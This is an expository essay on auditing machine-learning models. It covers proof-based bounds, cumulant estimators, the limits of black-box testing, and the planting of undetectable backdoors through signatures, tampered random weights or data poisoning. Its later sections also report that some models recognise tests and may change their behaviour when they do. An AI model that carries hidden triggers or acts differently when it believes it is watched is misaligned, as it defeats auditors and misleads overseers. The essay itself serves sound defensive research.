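The margin never falls below −1, but adding the minimum of f, which is 0, to the minimum of g, which is −11, gives a bound of −11. This bound is loose because, as with interval propagation, no input produces both minimums. Gross and colleagues tighten it by moving the average of g for each y into f. The new f is 0 for both values of y and what remains of g is at least −1, so the bound is exactly −1. This trick raised the average guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

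A more serious problem arises when the proof simplifies the weights themselves. The attention scores for all pairs of numbers form a table that is very nearly one pattern, which is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest. But computing this table means multiplying several weight matrices, which the shortest proofs have to avoid. Simplifying each matrix separately leaves a small error in each, and a sound bound has to cover the case where these errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude above the real error, and the accuracy bound was trivial.

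Such bounds can become very loose because they must allow for the worst case. If 100 errors of +1 or −1 have random signs, their sum is typically about 10 in magnitude, but the worst case is 100. If each of four layers introduces a similar tenfold overestimate and these multiply, the final bound is 10,000 times too large. Some of the 102 strategies did very badly for similar reasons. One that used a crude simplification of the last number's direct effect guaranteed an average accuracy of 3.38 × 10⁻⁶, or about 57 correct answers out of 16.8 million.

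Among proofs of equal length, the bounds were tighter for models whose attention table was closer to a single pattern. A loose bound can therefore be a sign that the auditor's account of the mechanism leaves something out, though it can also mean that nobody has found a way to show, with little computation, that the remaining terms cancel.

### A ReLU layer as an integral

These models lack the part of a network that is hardest to compress. A chain of k linear layers, each with m × m weights, can be multiplied out into one matrix, so it takes only m² numbers to describe. With ReLU units between the layers, the matrices can't be combined this way, and in general all km² weights matter.

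In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a layer of this kind in transformers that add two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. They wanted to bound what the layer's 512 ReLU units do in time proportional to the number of weights, without running the inputs, even though there are only 59² = 3,481 of them.

The model represents a number a by the angle ka, where k is a whole multiple of 2π/59, so that adding 59 brings the angle back to where it started. The layer receives the angle k(a + b)/2 and has to double it. In the model that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, nearly every unit worked mainly with one of four values of k. Apart from scale factors, unit i computes

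ReLU( cos( k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ ) )

where φᵢ is the unit's own offset. It then adds this to the score of each possible answer c with a weight of cos(kc + 2φᵢ). The offsets are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the units is like adding up thin rectangles to find the area under a curve. With infinitely many units, the sum would be an integral with a known value:

∫ ReLU( cos( k(a + b)/2 + φ ) ) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos( k(a + b − c) ), for φ from −π to π

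The right-hand side is largest when c equals a + b modulo 59, the correct answer. One short formula replaces all the units that share a value of k.

Yip and colleagues bound the gap between a finite sum of rectangles and the integral using the same idea as the slope bound for grids. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so at a distance d from φᵢ the curve differs from the height of unit i's rectangle by at most 2d. Adding up these bounds takes one pass through the units, and the total doesn't depend on a, b or c, so it holds for every input and every possible answer. They apply this bound only to the |x|/2 part of ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2, since the x/2 part is linear and can be compressed separately.

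The true error was between 3% and 5% of the integral's average size, but the bounds were between 48% and 70%. The bounds are loose because they count every mismatch as added error, whereas a surplus in one rectangle partly cancels a shortfall in the next. Yip and colleagues don't know how to count these cancellations efficiently. A bound below 100% shows that the integral explains part of what the layer does, but it doesn't prove that the model gives the right answer.

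In 100 of 151 models trained from different seeds, every unit's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. Those 100 models had 358 pairs of model and frequency, and the true errors were below 10% in 82% of the pairs.

The integral also leaves out weak responses at twice each unit's main frequency. Its contribution is multiplied by |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, so the signal almost disappears for some pairs of numbers. A formula with this factor explains 86% of the variation in the model's scores, but the same formula without it explains 98%. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to the weak responses, which strengthen the correct answer where the main signal is faint. An auditor who used only the integral would have predicted a weakness that the model mostly doesn't have.

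### Replacing a layer with a polynomial

Finding that integral took a lot of insight into one particular task. Belrose and Rigg (2025) give a method that doesn't require such insight in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a network made of weighted sums and units such as ReLU. For an MLP with one hidden layer, they derive the linear or quadratic function closest to it on average, assuming that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve, possibly in many dimensions) or a mixture of several.

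For a single ReLU unit whose input has mean 0 and variance 1, the best approximations are

linear: ReLU(x) ≈ 0.40 + 0.50x

quadratic: ReLU(x) ≈ 0.20 + 0.50x + 0.20x²

The linear approximation accounts for 73% of the variance in the unit's output and the quadratic one for 97%. The coefficients are exact apart from rounding, because the averages that define them have formulas for ReLU and GELU. The same approach works for the gated units in many recent transformers.

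The polynomial is only an approximation, and its error on a particular input has no bound. At x = −4, the real unit outputs 0, but the quadratic gives 1.4. A Gaussian input falls below −4 only about once in 30,000 draws, so this barely affects the average error. But an auditor looking for rare violations may care most about these inputs.

Belrose and Rigg tested their method on a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. Quadratic approximations accounted for over 95% of the variance in its outputs on artificial images with the same averages and correlations as the real digits. Solving for these quadratics exactly would have required a matrix with about 95 billion entries, because a 784-pixel image has 307,720 squares and products of pixels. They therefore started from the solution for a simpler Gaussian and improved it by training on samples.

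Some evidence suggests that the approximations pick up what the network uses. The linear version depends on only ten directions in the 784-dimensional space of images. When Belrose and Rigg removed those directions from the images, the original network did little better than guessing, although people could still read the digits. This supports using polynomials to understand a layer or to look for ways to attack it, but not using them as sound bounds.

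### Estimates that give up on proof

Sound bounds become very loose because they must allow for every small error pushing in the same direction. The Alignment Research Center instead proposes estimators that treat quantities as independent, or errors as cancelling, unless there is a known reason to do otherwise.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the structure of the model and the detector implies that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three separate probabilities takes about three million runs, while seeing one catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ runs. But if the conditions have a common cause and always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, and the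 estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ is a trillion times too low. Without the independence assumption, the lowest upper bound that follows from the three probabilities is one in a million.

The organisation calls its estimators mechanistic. It has no formal definition of the word, but the main rule is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a rough argument gives an estimate of 0 for the average output of a model with n-bit inputs, and the model then outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because under this rule the test results alone are no reason to expect a 1 on any other input. A mechanistic estimate of 1 would require an explanation of why the model always outputs 1.

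The organisation expects such explanations to exist, so relying on them may be less of a handicap than it seems. Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits, and a simple argument predicts that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true share is 49%. Over 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, a gap that large can't be due to chance. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and the output is 1 for about 49% of their 1,024 combinations. An explanation that names those ten bits lets the estimator find the exact share by checking 1,024 cases, whereas a sampler would need about 10,000 runs just to detect the gap.

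The matching sampling principle turns this expectation into a conjecture. It says that every architecture has a mechanistic estimator, and every set of weights has an explanation not much longer than the weights themselves, such that for any number of runs N,

squared error ≤ (variance of the model's output)/N

with computation roughly equal to N runs of the model. This is the error that random sampling would have at the same cost. The conjecture needs one more condition, because otherwise the explanation could simply contain the answer. The estimator therefore has to do this well on average over randomly chosen questions about the model.

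An estimator that never does worse than sampling needs much more work than sampling does, but the hope is that it will do much better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

### Cumulant propagation

The main estimator so far follows a probability distribution through the network, layer by layer, instead of individual inputs. It describes the distribution by its cumulants. The first cumulants are the means, and the second are the variances and covariances. All higher cumulants are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far the distribution is from Gaussian.

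Suppose that one ReLU unit receives z = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Then z is also Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. For a Gaussian input with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average output of a ReLU unit is

μ · Φ(μ/σ) + σ · φ(μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to its left. Here the average is φ(0) = 0.399, and a similar formula gives a variance of 0.341. Both are exact, and nobody has run the unit on anything. Random sampling would need about 340,000 runs to get the average with a standard error of 0.001.

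Approximation starts in the second layer. Suppose a unit there computes ReLU(h₁ − h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of two independent units like the first. The difference h₁ − h₂ has mean 0 and variance 0.682. If it were Gaussian, the average output would be 0.329, but the true value is 0.282. The difference isn't Gaussian because it is exactly zero a quarter of the time, when both units are off. Including the fourth cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.313, which removes about a third of the error.

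Two units are a hard case for this method. Sums of many independent terms are close to Gaussian, so the estimates improve as the layer gets wider. If the second-layer unit receives 256 independent units, half added and half subtracted, even the simple Gaussian estimate is only about 0.04% too high.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extend this to whole networks. They track cumulants up to a chosen order K. They can compute exactly how each multiplication by a weight matrix changes the cumulants, but each layer of ReLU units requires an infinite series, which they cut short. If the network has n units per layer, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as n grows, but the method has to store about nᴷ cumulants. For 256 units, that is 65,536 numbers at order 2 and 16.8 million at order 3. From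 order 3 upwards, a more compact representation reduces the work by roughly a factor of n.

The covariance between two different units shrinks as the network gets wider, so the discarded part of the series shrinks too. But a unit's variance doesn't shrink, and cutting that series short leaves an error that remains however wide the network is. Wu and colleagues therefore handle repeated units separately. When they left out this step and a related correction, the error stopped falling as width increased.

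### Results on random networks

Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. With four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions beat random sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computing budget. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that in some cases these versions reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It also says that they often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised the code for real hardware.

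The method's advantage over sampling shrinks with depth. It was around a factor of 1,000 with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the order-4 version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues prove that for any fixed depth, their method needs about n times less computation than sampling once the network is wide enough and the required error is small enough. The proof covers units that compute polynomials, not ReLU, but they believe it extends to other units. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep networks, or on narrow ones when the required error is tiny.

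The results on rare events matter more for audits. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer of units so that each one outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the average output a probability. They then gave the order-3 cumulant method about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. With that many samples, sampling is less accurate than always guessing zero when the probability is below 1 in 5,695. The cumulant method had a typical error of under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that, or about 1 in 570,000. It was more accurate than all the alternatives tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

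This goes well beyond what a clean sample can show, but the errors are averages over many random networks, so the method gives neither a sound bound nor a confidence bound for any one of them. If a network violates the assumptions, the estimate can be far too low without any warning.

### What changes when the network is trained

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because their activations are nearly Gaussian and the low-order cumulants capture most of the departure from Gaussian. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and a method that drops them would miss their effect. Wu and colleagues saw a possible sign of this when they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. The training worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training on samples, which they suggest may be because their guarantees cover only random weights.

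Some work has dealt with networks that are at least partly trained. According to Wu and colleagues, Fischer and colleagues used means and covariances in 2022 to train small models on tasks such as digit recognition, so second-order methods have some use outside random networks. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer. It didn't expect cumulant propagation to work for these networks, and was instead trying to have the explanation supply a polynomial description of the network.

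In its 2026 posts, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) still treats trained networks as an open problem. It proposes giving the estimator advice about which high-order departures to track and updating that advice at every training step. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher admits that the group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. He adds that continued failure to find good small examples would be a huge red flag.

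### Objections and replies

The transformers in this work are small enough to check without a proof. One has 16.8 million possible inputs and another has 3,481. The researchers chose them partly because they could find the true answers by brute force and compare. Grouped proofs would be more useful for larger models, because the computation they need grows much more slowly than the computation needed to list every input. Gross and colleagues also tried their approach on 604 further models with various sequence lengths. But the approach requires someone to find the model's mechanism first, and they found it for a task with a very simple solution. Even there, they couldn't shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying numbers to the output.

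Random sampling also gives much higher accuracy bounds on these models than the grouped proof does. If a model gets 99.92% of sequences right, 3,000 random draws will typically contain two or three errors, which supports a claim of about 99.7% accuracy with 95% confidence. The grouped proof guarantees 95.31% on average. Sampling is the better choice for an auditor who wants to know the accuracy. The proof is useful if the auditor can't accept a 5% chance of being wrong, or wants to know which groups of inputs are certainly safe. It also still applies if the input distribution changes, because the auditor can recalculate the total probability of the proven groups under the new distribution.

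The main weakness of the Alignment Research Center's estimates is that they rest on an unproved conjecture containing an undefined term. The organisation replies that mathematicians and physicists have nearly always explained surprising patterns eventually. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, its executive director says he thinks it very likely that every computational pattern has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. He puts the chance of reaching the organisation's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%. He also accepts that nobody can currently predict from the weights how often GPT-5.6 solves a simple class of maths problems, although anyone can measure it.

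I think the history of mathematics is better evidence for the first bet than for the second. Its support for the second seems weak because people choose which patterns to study and may spend decades on one.

Even if both bets paid off, an auditor would still face two practical problems. The first is the input distribution, because the results so far assume Gaussian inputs and no known formula describes the prompts people send to an assistant. The organisation suggests learning the distribution from samples and reserving mechanistic analysis for the model. It reasons that training may have shaped the model to look good to its developers, while nothing comparable shapes inputs that come from nature. It says it has spent little time on the details.

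The other problem is that the finished weights may not be enough to build an explanation. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that no efficient method can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, studying them efficiently would reveal nothing more than the network's inputs and outputs do. The organisation therefore plans to build the explanation during training, using an amount of compute comparable to that of the training itself. An outside auditor who receives only the finished weights couldn't do this, and would need the developer to build the explanation or hand over a record of the training run.

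## What no set of queries can rule out

Suppose an auditor has run the lender's model on 10,000 applications and found no violations. Imagine a second model that makes the same predictions except on one application the auditor didn't test, where it violates the property. Both models would have given the same 10,000 answers, so the auditor can't tell from those answers which one the lender is using. The same is true of any finite list of queries, however well chosen, that leaves out at least one possible input.

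Seeing whole probability distributions doesn't rule out the other model, because it can match those too. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a general version of this argument for language models. A test can verify a hypothesis about a model only if no other hypothesis implies the same distribution of test results. Passing a test therefore narrows the possibilities to a set of models, some of which may behave badly outside the test. Santos-Grueiro doesn't conclude that tests are useless, since they still find failures and measure how well a model complies under the tested conditions.

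### The premise behind each method

Any claim that goes beyond the list needs a premise about the inputs, the weights or the way the model was trained.

| Method | Premise that extends the result beyond the checked inputs |
|---|---|
| Listing every input | No input outside the list will occur in use |
| Random sampling | Inputs in use follow the distribution that the auditor sampled |
| Covering arrays | Every violation depends on at most t features |
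| Grids | The weights imply a maximum slope |
| Region proofs and compact proofs | The deployed program computes what the weights in the proof imply |
| Forecasts of the worst query | The highest scores keep following a straight line |
| Cumulant propagation | The weights contain no important structure that the low-order cumulants miss |

Random sampling requires no knowledge of the model, and it avoids the two-model argument only by making a weaker claim. A sample of n applications with no violations supports an upper limit of about 3/n on the violation rate, and a model that fails on one application in a million is well within that limit.

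An auditor who knows the type of model may need far fewer queries. If the lender's score is a weighted sum of 20 yes/no features, the auditor can submit one application with every feature at 0 and 20 that each change a single feature to 1. Those 21 queries reveal the whole formula, which determines all 1,048,576 scores. If the model is a neural network instead, the same queries determine only the scores they return.

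Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, study this premise in a setting where the audited company may cheat. The company tells the auditor what type of model it uses and answers the queries. It may then switch to any other model of that type that would have given the same answers. The auditor wants to know how much the switch could change the measured property.

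Suppose the property is the difference in approval rates between two groups, each with 524,288 possible applications. The auditor queries 10,000 from each group and finds equal rates. If the company's type of model can represent any function, the company can switch to a model that approves all the remaining applications from one group and rejects all those from the other, making the difference 98 percentage points. That figure depends on how many applications the auditor queried, but not on which ones, so no strategy for choosing them beats random sampling. In experiments on tabular data, Godinot and colleagues found a strong connection between how easily a type of model can fit random labels and how much manipulation of this kind it allows.

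### How wrong an estimate from random tests can be

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a single-author preprint, calculates how much damage an unseen exception can do. The model has a trigger, which is a condition on the input that changes the model's behaviour. On all other inputs, its outputs are exactly those of a safe model. Each output has a loss between 0 (harmless) and 1 (as bad as possible), and the tester wants to estimate the average loss in use. Three numbers matter:

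- ε is the probability that a test input meets the trigger condition.
- δ is the probability that an input in use meets it.
- L is the difference in average loss between triggered inputs and all others.

For any way of estimating the average loss from m random test inputs, the expected error on at least one of the two models is at least

(δL/4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ

With 1,000 tests, a trigger that occurs in 1 test input in 10,000 but in half of real inputs, and L = 1, this is

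(0.5/4) × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.125 × 0.905 ≈ 0.11

With these numbers, the safe model has an average loss of 0 and the other has 0.5. There is a 90.5% chance that 1,000 tests include no triggered input, in which case the tester sees the same results from either model. Whatever estimate the tester gives, its errors for the two models add up to at least 0.5, so they average at least 0.25. Multiplying by 0.905 gives 0.23, about twice the published bound. Srivastava loses a factor of two by first turning the estimate into a yes/no decision, so the formula is correct but somewhat understates the tester's minimum error.

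The error is large because the trigger is 5,000 times more common in use than in testing. This can happen without anyone hiding anything. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that its developers test mostly in good weather and then sell to someone who lives where it snows. Running 30,000 tests would lower the bound to about 0.006, because the tests would have a 95% chance of including a triggered input. But finding one would show only that the trigger exists. The tester would still need information about use to learn how often the trigger will occur there.

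### Why choosing queries adaptively may not help

An adaptive tester chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers and doesn't have to stick to the test distribution. This helps a lot in the driving example, because the tester can think of snow and test the car in it. It doesn't help if the triggers follow no pattern the tester can guess.

Srivastava constructs such triggers with a hash function, which assigns each input a number between 0 and 1. An input is a trigger if its number is below ε. The function comes at random from a family in which the numbers for any m different inputs are independent of each other. However many harmless answers the tester has seen, the next new input therefore still has a probability of ε of being a trigger. There are no near misses to follow either, because every other input gets exactly the safe model's output. The chance of finding a trigger in m queries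 is at most mε, or 10% in the example. The lower bound on the error is

(εL/4) · (1 − mε)

For the same 1,000 queries, this bound is only 0.0000225, about 5,000 times smaller than the bound for random tests. It is so small because randomly scattered triggers are, on average, as rare in use as in testing. The average loss in use is then about 1 in 10,000, and a tester who always answered zero would usually be off by about that much. The result therefore shows that an adaptive tester may be unable to tell a rate of 1 in 10,000 from zero, not that they could miss a common danger. That could still matter for a service that answers 100 million queries a day.

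For a trigger to be both unguessable in testing and common in use, someone has to know where the triggers are and send them. Srivastava shows that this is possible with a trapdoor function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. Each input has two parts and is a trigger when the function maps one part to the other. Someone with the secret can turn any value of the other part into a triggered input, so δ can be 1. A tester who guesses pairs of n-bit strings has only a 2⁻ⁿ chance of finding a trigger with each query.

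An auditor who can read the function from the weights can construct an input with this trigger by picking any value for one part and applying the function to get the other. Srivastava therefore has to assume that the tester can't compute the function.

### Planted triggers that no efficient tester can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes triggers that are harder to expose. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. A dishonest company could plant a trigger, or backdoor, and then sell applicants tiny changes that guarantee approval, such as different last digits in the loan amount.

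One construction uses digital signatures. Only the owner of a secret key can feasibly sign messages, but anyone can check the signatures with a public key. The dishonest company adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. The check overrides the classifier's prediction only when part of the input is a valid signature for the rest.

Secure signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it. If they do exist, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A tester with unlimited time could try every possible signature. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help an efficient tester find more, because old signatures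 don't make it feasible to forge new ones.

Access to the weights helps only partly. Goldwasser and colleagues don't disguise the signature check, so an auditor may notice a component that has no business in a loan model. The auditor could then reject the model, but still couldn't produce an input that triggers the component. Training the model a little further doesn't reliably remove the check. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network, with one extra layer, so that it makes the same predictions and ordinary gradient training leaves its weights unchanged.

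Another of their constructions defeats weight access too, though only for a simple type of network. The network has one hidden layer of cosine units with random weights, and only the output layer learns from data. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the cosines. A dishonest trainer draws the random weights from a special distribution, so that adding one secret vector to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since

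cos(z + π) = −cos z

the sum changes sign and the label flips. Telling these weights from honest ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers also use to design encryption that quantum computers can't break. The trainer can follow the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers.

This also limits what verifiers can prove. A sound verifier can never certify that small changes to the input won't flip the tampered network's labels, because every input has a close neighbour with the opposite label. If an efficient sound verifier could certify even a modest share of honest networks, its results would distinguish them from tampered ones, which the assumption rules out. It must therefore fail to certify nearly all honest networks of this type, even if some of them are perfectly robust.

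The construction has weaknesses as an attack. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and learn the secret vector. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that people without the secret can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better. The paper's own construction gives the trainer a real advantage in some deep networks. The secret lets the trainer find very different inputs with almost identical outputs, and even unlimited computing power would barely help anyone tell the tampered weights from honest ones. But the network's first layer must be random and stay fixed during training, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. Current language models generally train their first layer, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

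Goldwasser and colleagues suggest two remedies that don't require finding the trigger. One is for the trainer to prove that they ran the agreed procedure, using random numbers that the customer supplied or that several parties generated together. This takes considerably more computation than ordinary training, and it is much harder to arrange when the customer also relies on the trainer's expertise to choose the procedure. The other is to add random noise to each input several times and average the predictions. This removes the effect of any change much smaller than the noise, but a trainer who knows the noise level can plant a trigger that needs a larger change. Adding more noise to counter this makes the model less accurate.

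### Whether trained models are like this

The audit's own queries can't establish that ordinary training avoids hidden exceptions like these. An auditor could reasonably assume that it does, because all these models are worst cases that someone built on purpose, and it would be strange if ordinary training produced a lender's model with an exception for exactly one application. Srivastava also accepts that the bounds don't imply that typical trained models have such triggers. But an auditor who relies on this assumption should say what supports it, such as a record of similar models that later proved free of hidden exceptions.

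*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), another single-author preprint, makes the reply more precise for attackers who act through the training data. Suppose an attacker plants a trigger only by labelling examples as triggered or not, and the model then recognises new triggers from the same distribution. The training procedure has then learned the trigger condition from those examples, so anyone with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure to get a detector. If no efficient procedure can learn the condition, the attacker can't plant it this way either.

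Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. The attacker and defender had the same number of labelled examples.

| Secret condition | Attacker's model, new sequences | Defender's detector, new sequences |
|---|---|---|
| The number in one secret position is at least 512 | 86–94% correct | 85–93% correct |
| A secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, modulo 1,024, is at least 512 | 50–51% correct | 48–51% correct |

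With the weighted sum, the attacker's models were 82% to 87% accurate on their training examples, so they had memorised many of the labels without learning the rule.

This result is reassuring about one type of attacker, but it doesn't help an auditor who has found no violations, because that auditor has no triggered examples to learn from. Kaneko treated getting those examples as a separate problem and tried to solve it for triggers that require several particular strings to appear together, using the attacked model itself to search for likely triggers. The results were good enough to build an accurate detector for triggers of up to eight strings, but most attempts failed with ten. Kaneko also gave the search the exact malicious response to look for, which an auditor often wouldn't know. The theorem doesn't apply to attackers who edit the weights or tamper with the random numbers, as in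 the cryptographic constructions.

Models may also respond differently to tests even if no one planted a trigger. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that 12 models could distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use, scoring between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can also change their behaviour when they detect a test.

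The scores measure how well models can recognise a test, but Li and colleagues didn't measure how often models act on that ability. If a model behaves differently when an input doesn't look like a test, the trigger is rare in testing and common in use. The 3/n bound would still hold for inputs like those in the test, but more tests of the same kind would reveal little about ordinary use. Using real requests as test inputs should make the results more representative of ordinary use, unless the model can recognise the test from something else.

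### What each level of access adds

Suppose the property is "no response contains another customer's email address". An auditor with output access runs 5,000 randomly drawn prompts once each and finds no leak. They can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.06% of responses to prompts from that distribution leak an address. Any one of the 5,000 prompts could still produce a leak half the time.

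With probability access, the auditor can bound how often responses to a single prompt violate the property. If they list responses whose probabilities add up to 0.999, and none of them contains an address, then at most 0.1% of responses to that prompt can contain one. This bound requires no assumption about which prompts are common, but it doesn't cover any other prompt.

An auditor with the weights can try to prove the property for prompts that nobody has run. In principle, one proof could cover every prompt up to some length. But the existing proofs that cover whole input domains are for small networks, and even full access to a model doesn't guarantee that a short proof exists.

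| Access | What the auditor can add | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Actual violations, and confidence bounds on their rate under the sampled distribution | Violations on inputs outside the sample, and responses too rare to appear |
| Probabilities | Sound bounds on how often each queried prompt leads to a violation | Violations on prompts that the auditor didn't query |
| Weights | Sound bounds for whole regions or domains, and signs of suspicious components | Violations in networks too large to verify, and triggers hidden in the random numbers |
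| Weights and a verified training record | Proof that the trainer used the agreed data, procedure and random numbers | Faults that honest training produces |

Godinot and colleagues and Santos-Grueiro both conclude that auditors need more than output access. The table supports this conclusion, but access to realistic inputs can matter just as much. One of Srivastava's theorems concerns a probe, a program that reads the model's internals and predicts whether an input has set off the trigger. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time on triggered inputs and equally often on others. Under the theorem, an auditor then needs about 62,000 inputs from real use and as many from testing to estimate the average loss in use to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

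An auditor who has real inputs doesn't need the probe to get this guarantee. They could run the model on 738 of those inputs, average the losses, and apply the same inequality that Srivastava uses. The theorem avoids the limits on testing mainly because it assumes the auditor has inputs from real use, which the bound for random tests does not assume. But records of past use won't contain a planted trigger that its owner hasn't used yet, so an auditor who is worried about the trainer still needs the weights and evidence of how the trainer produced them.
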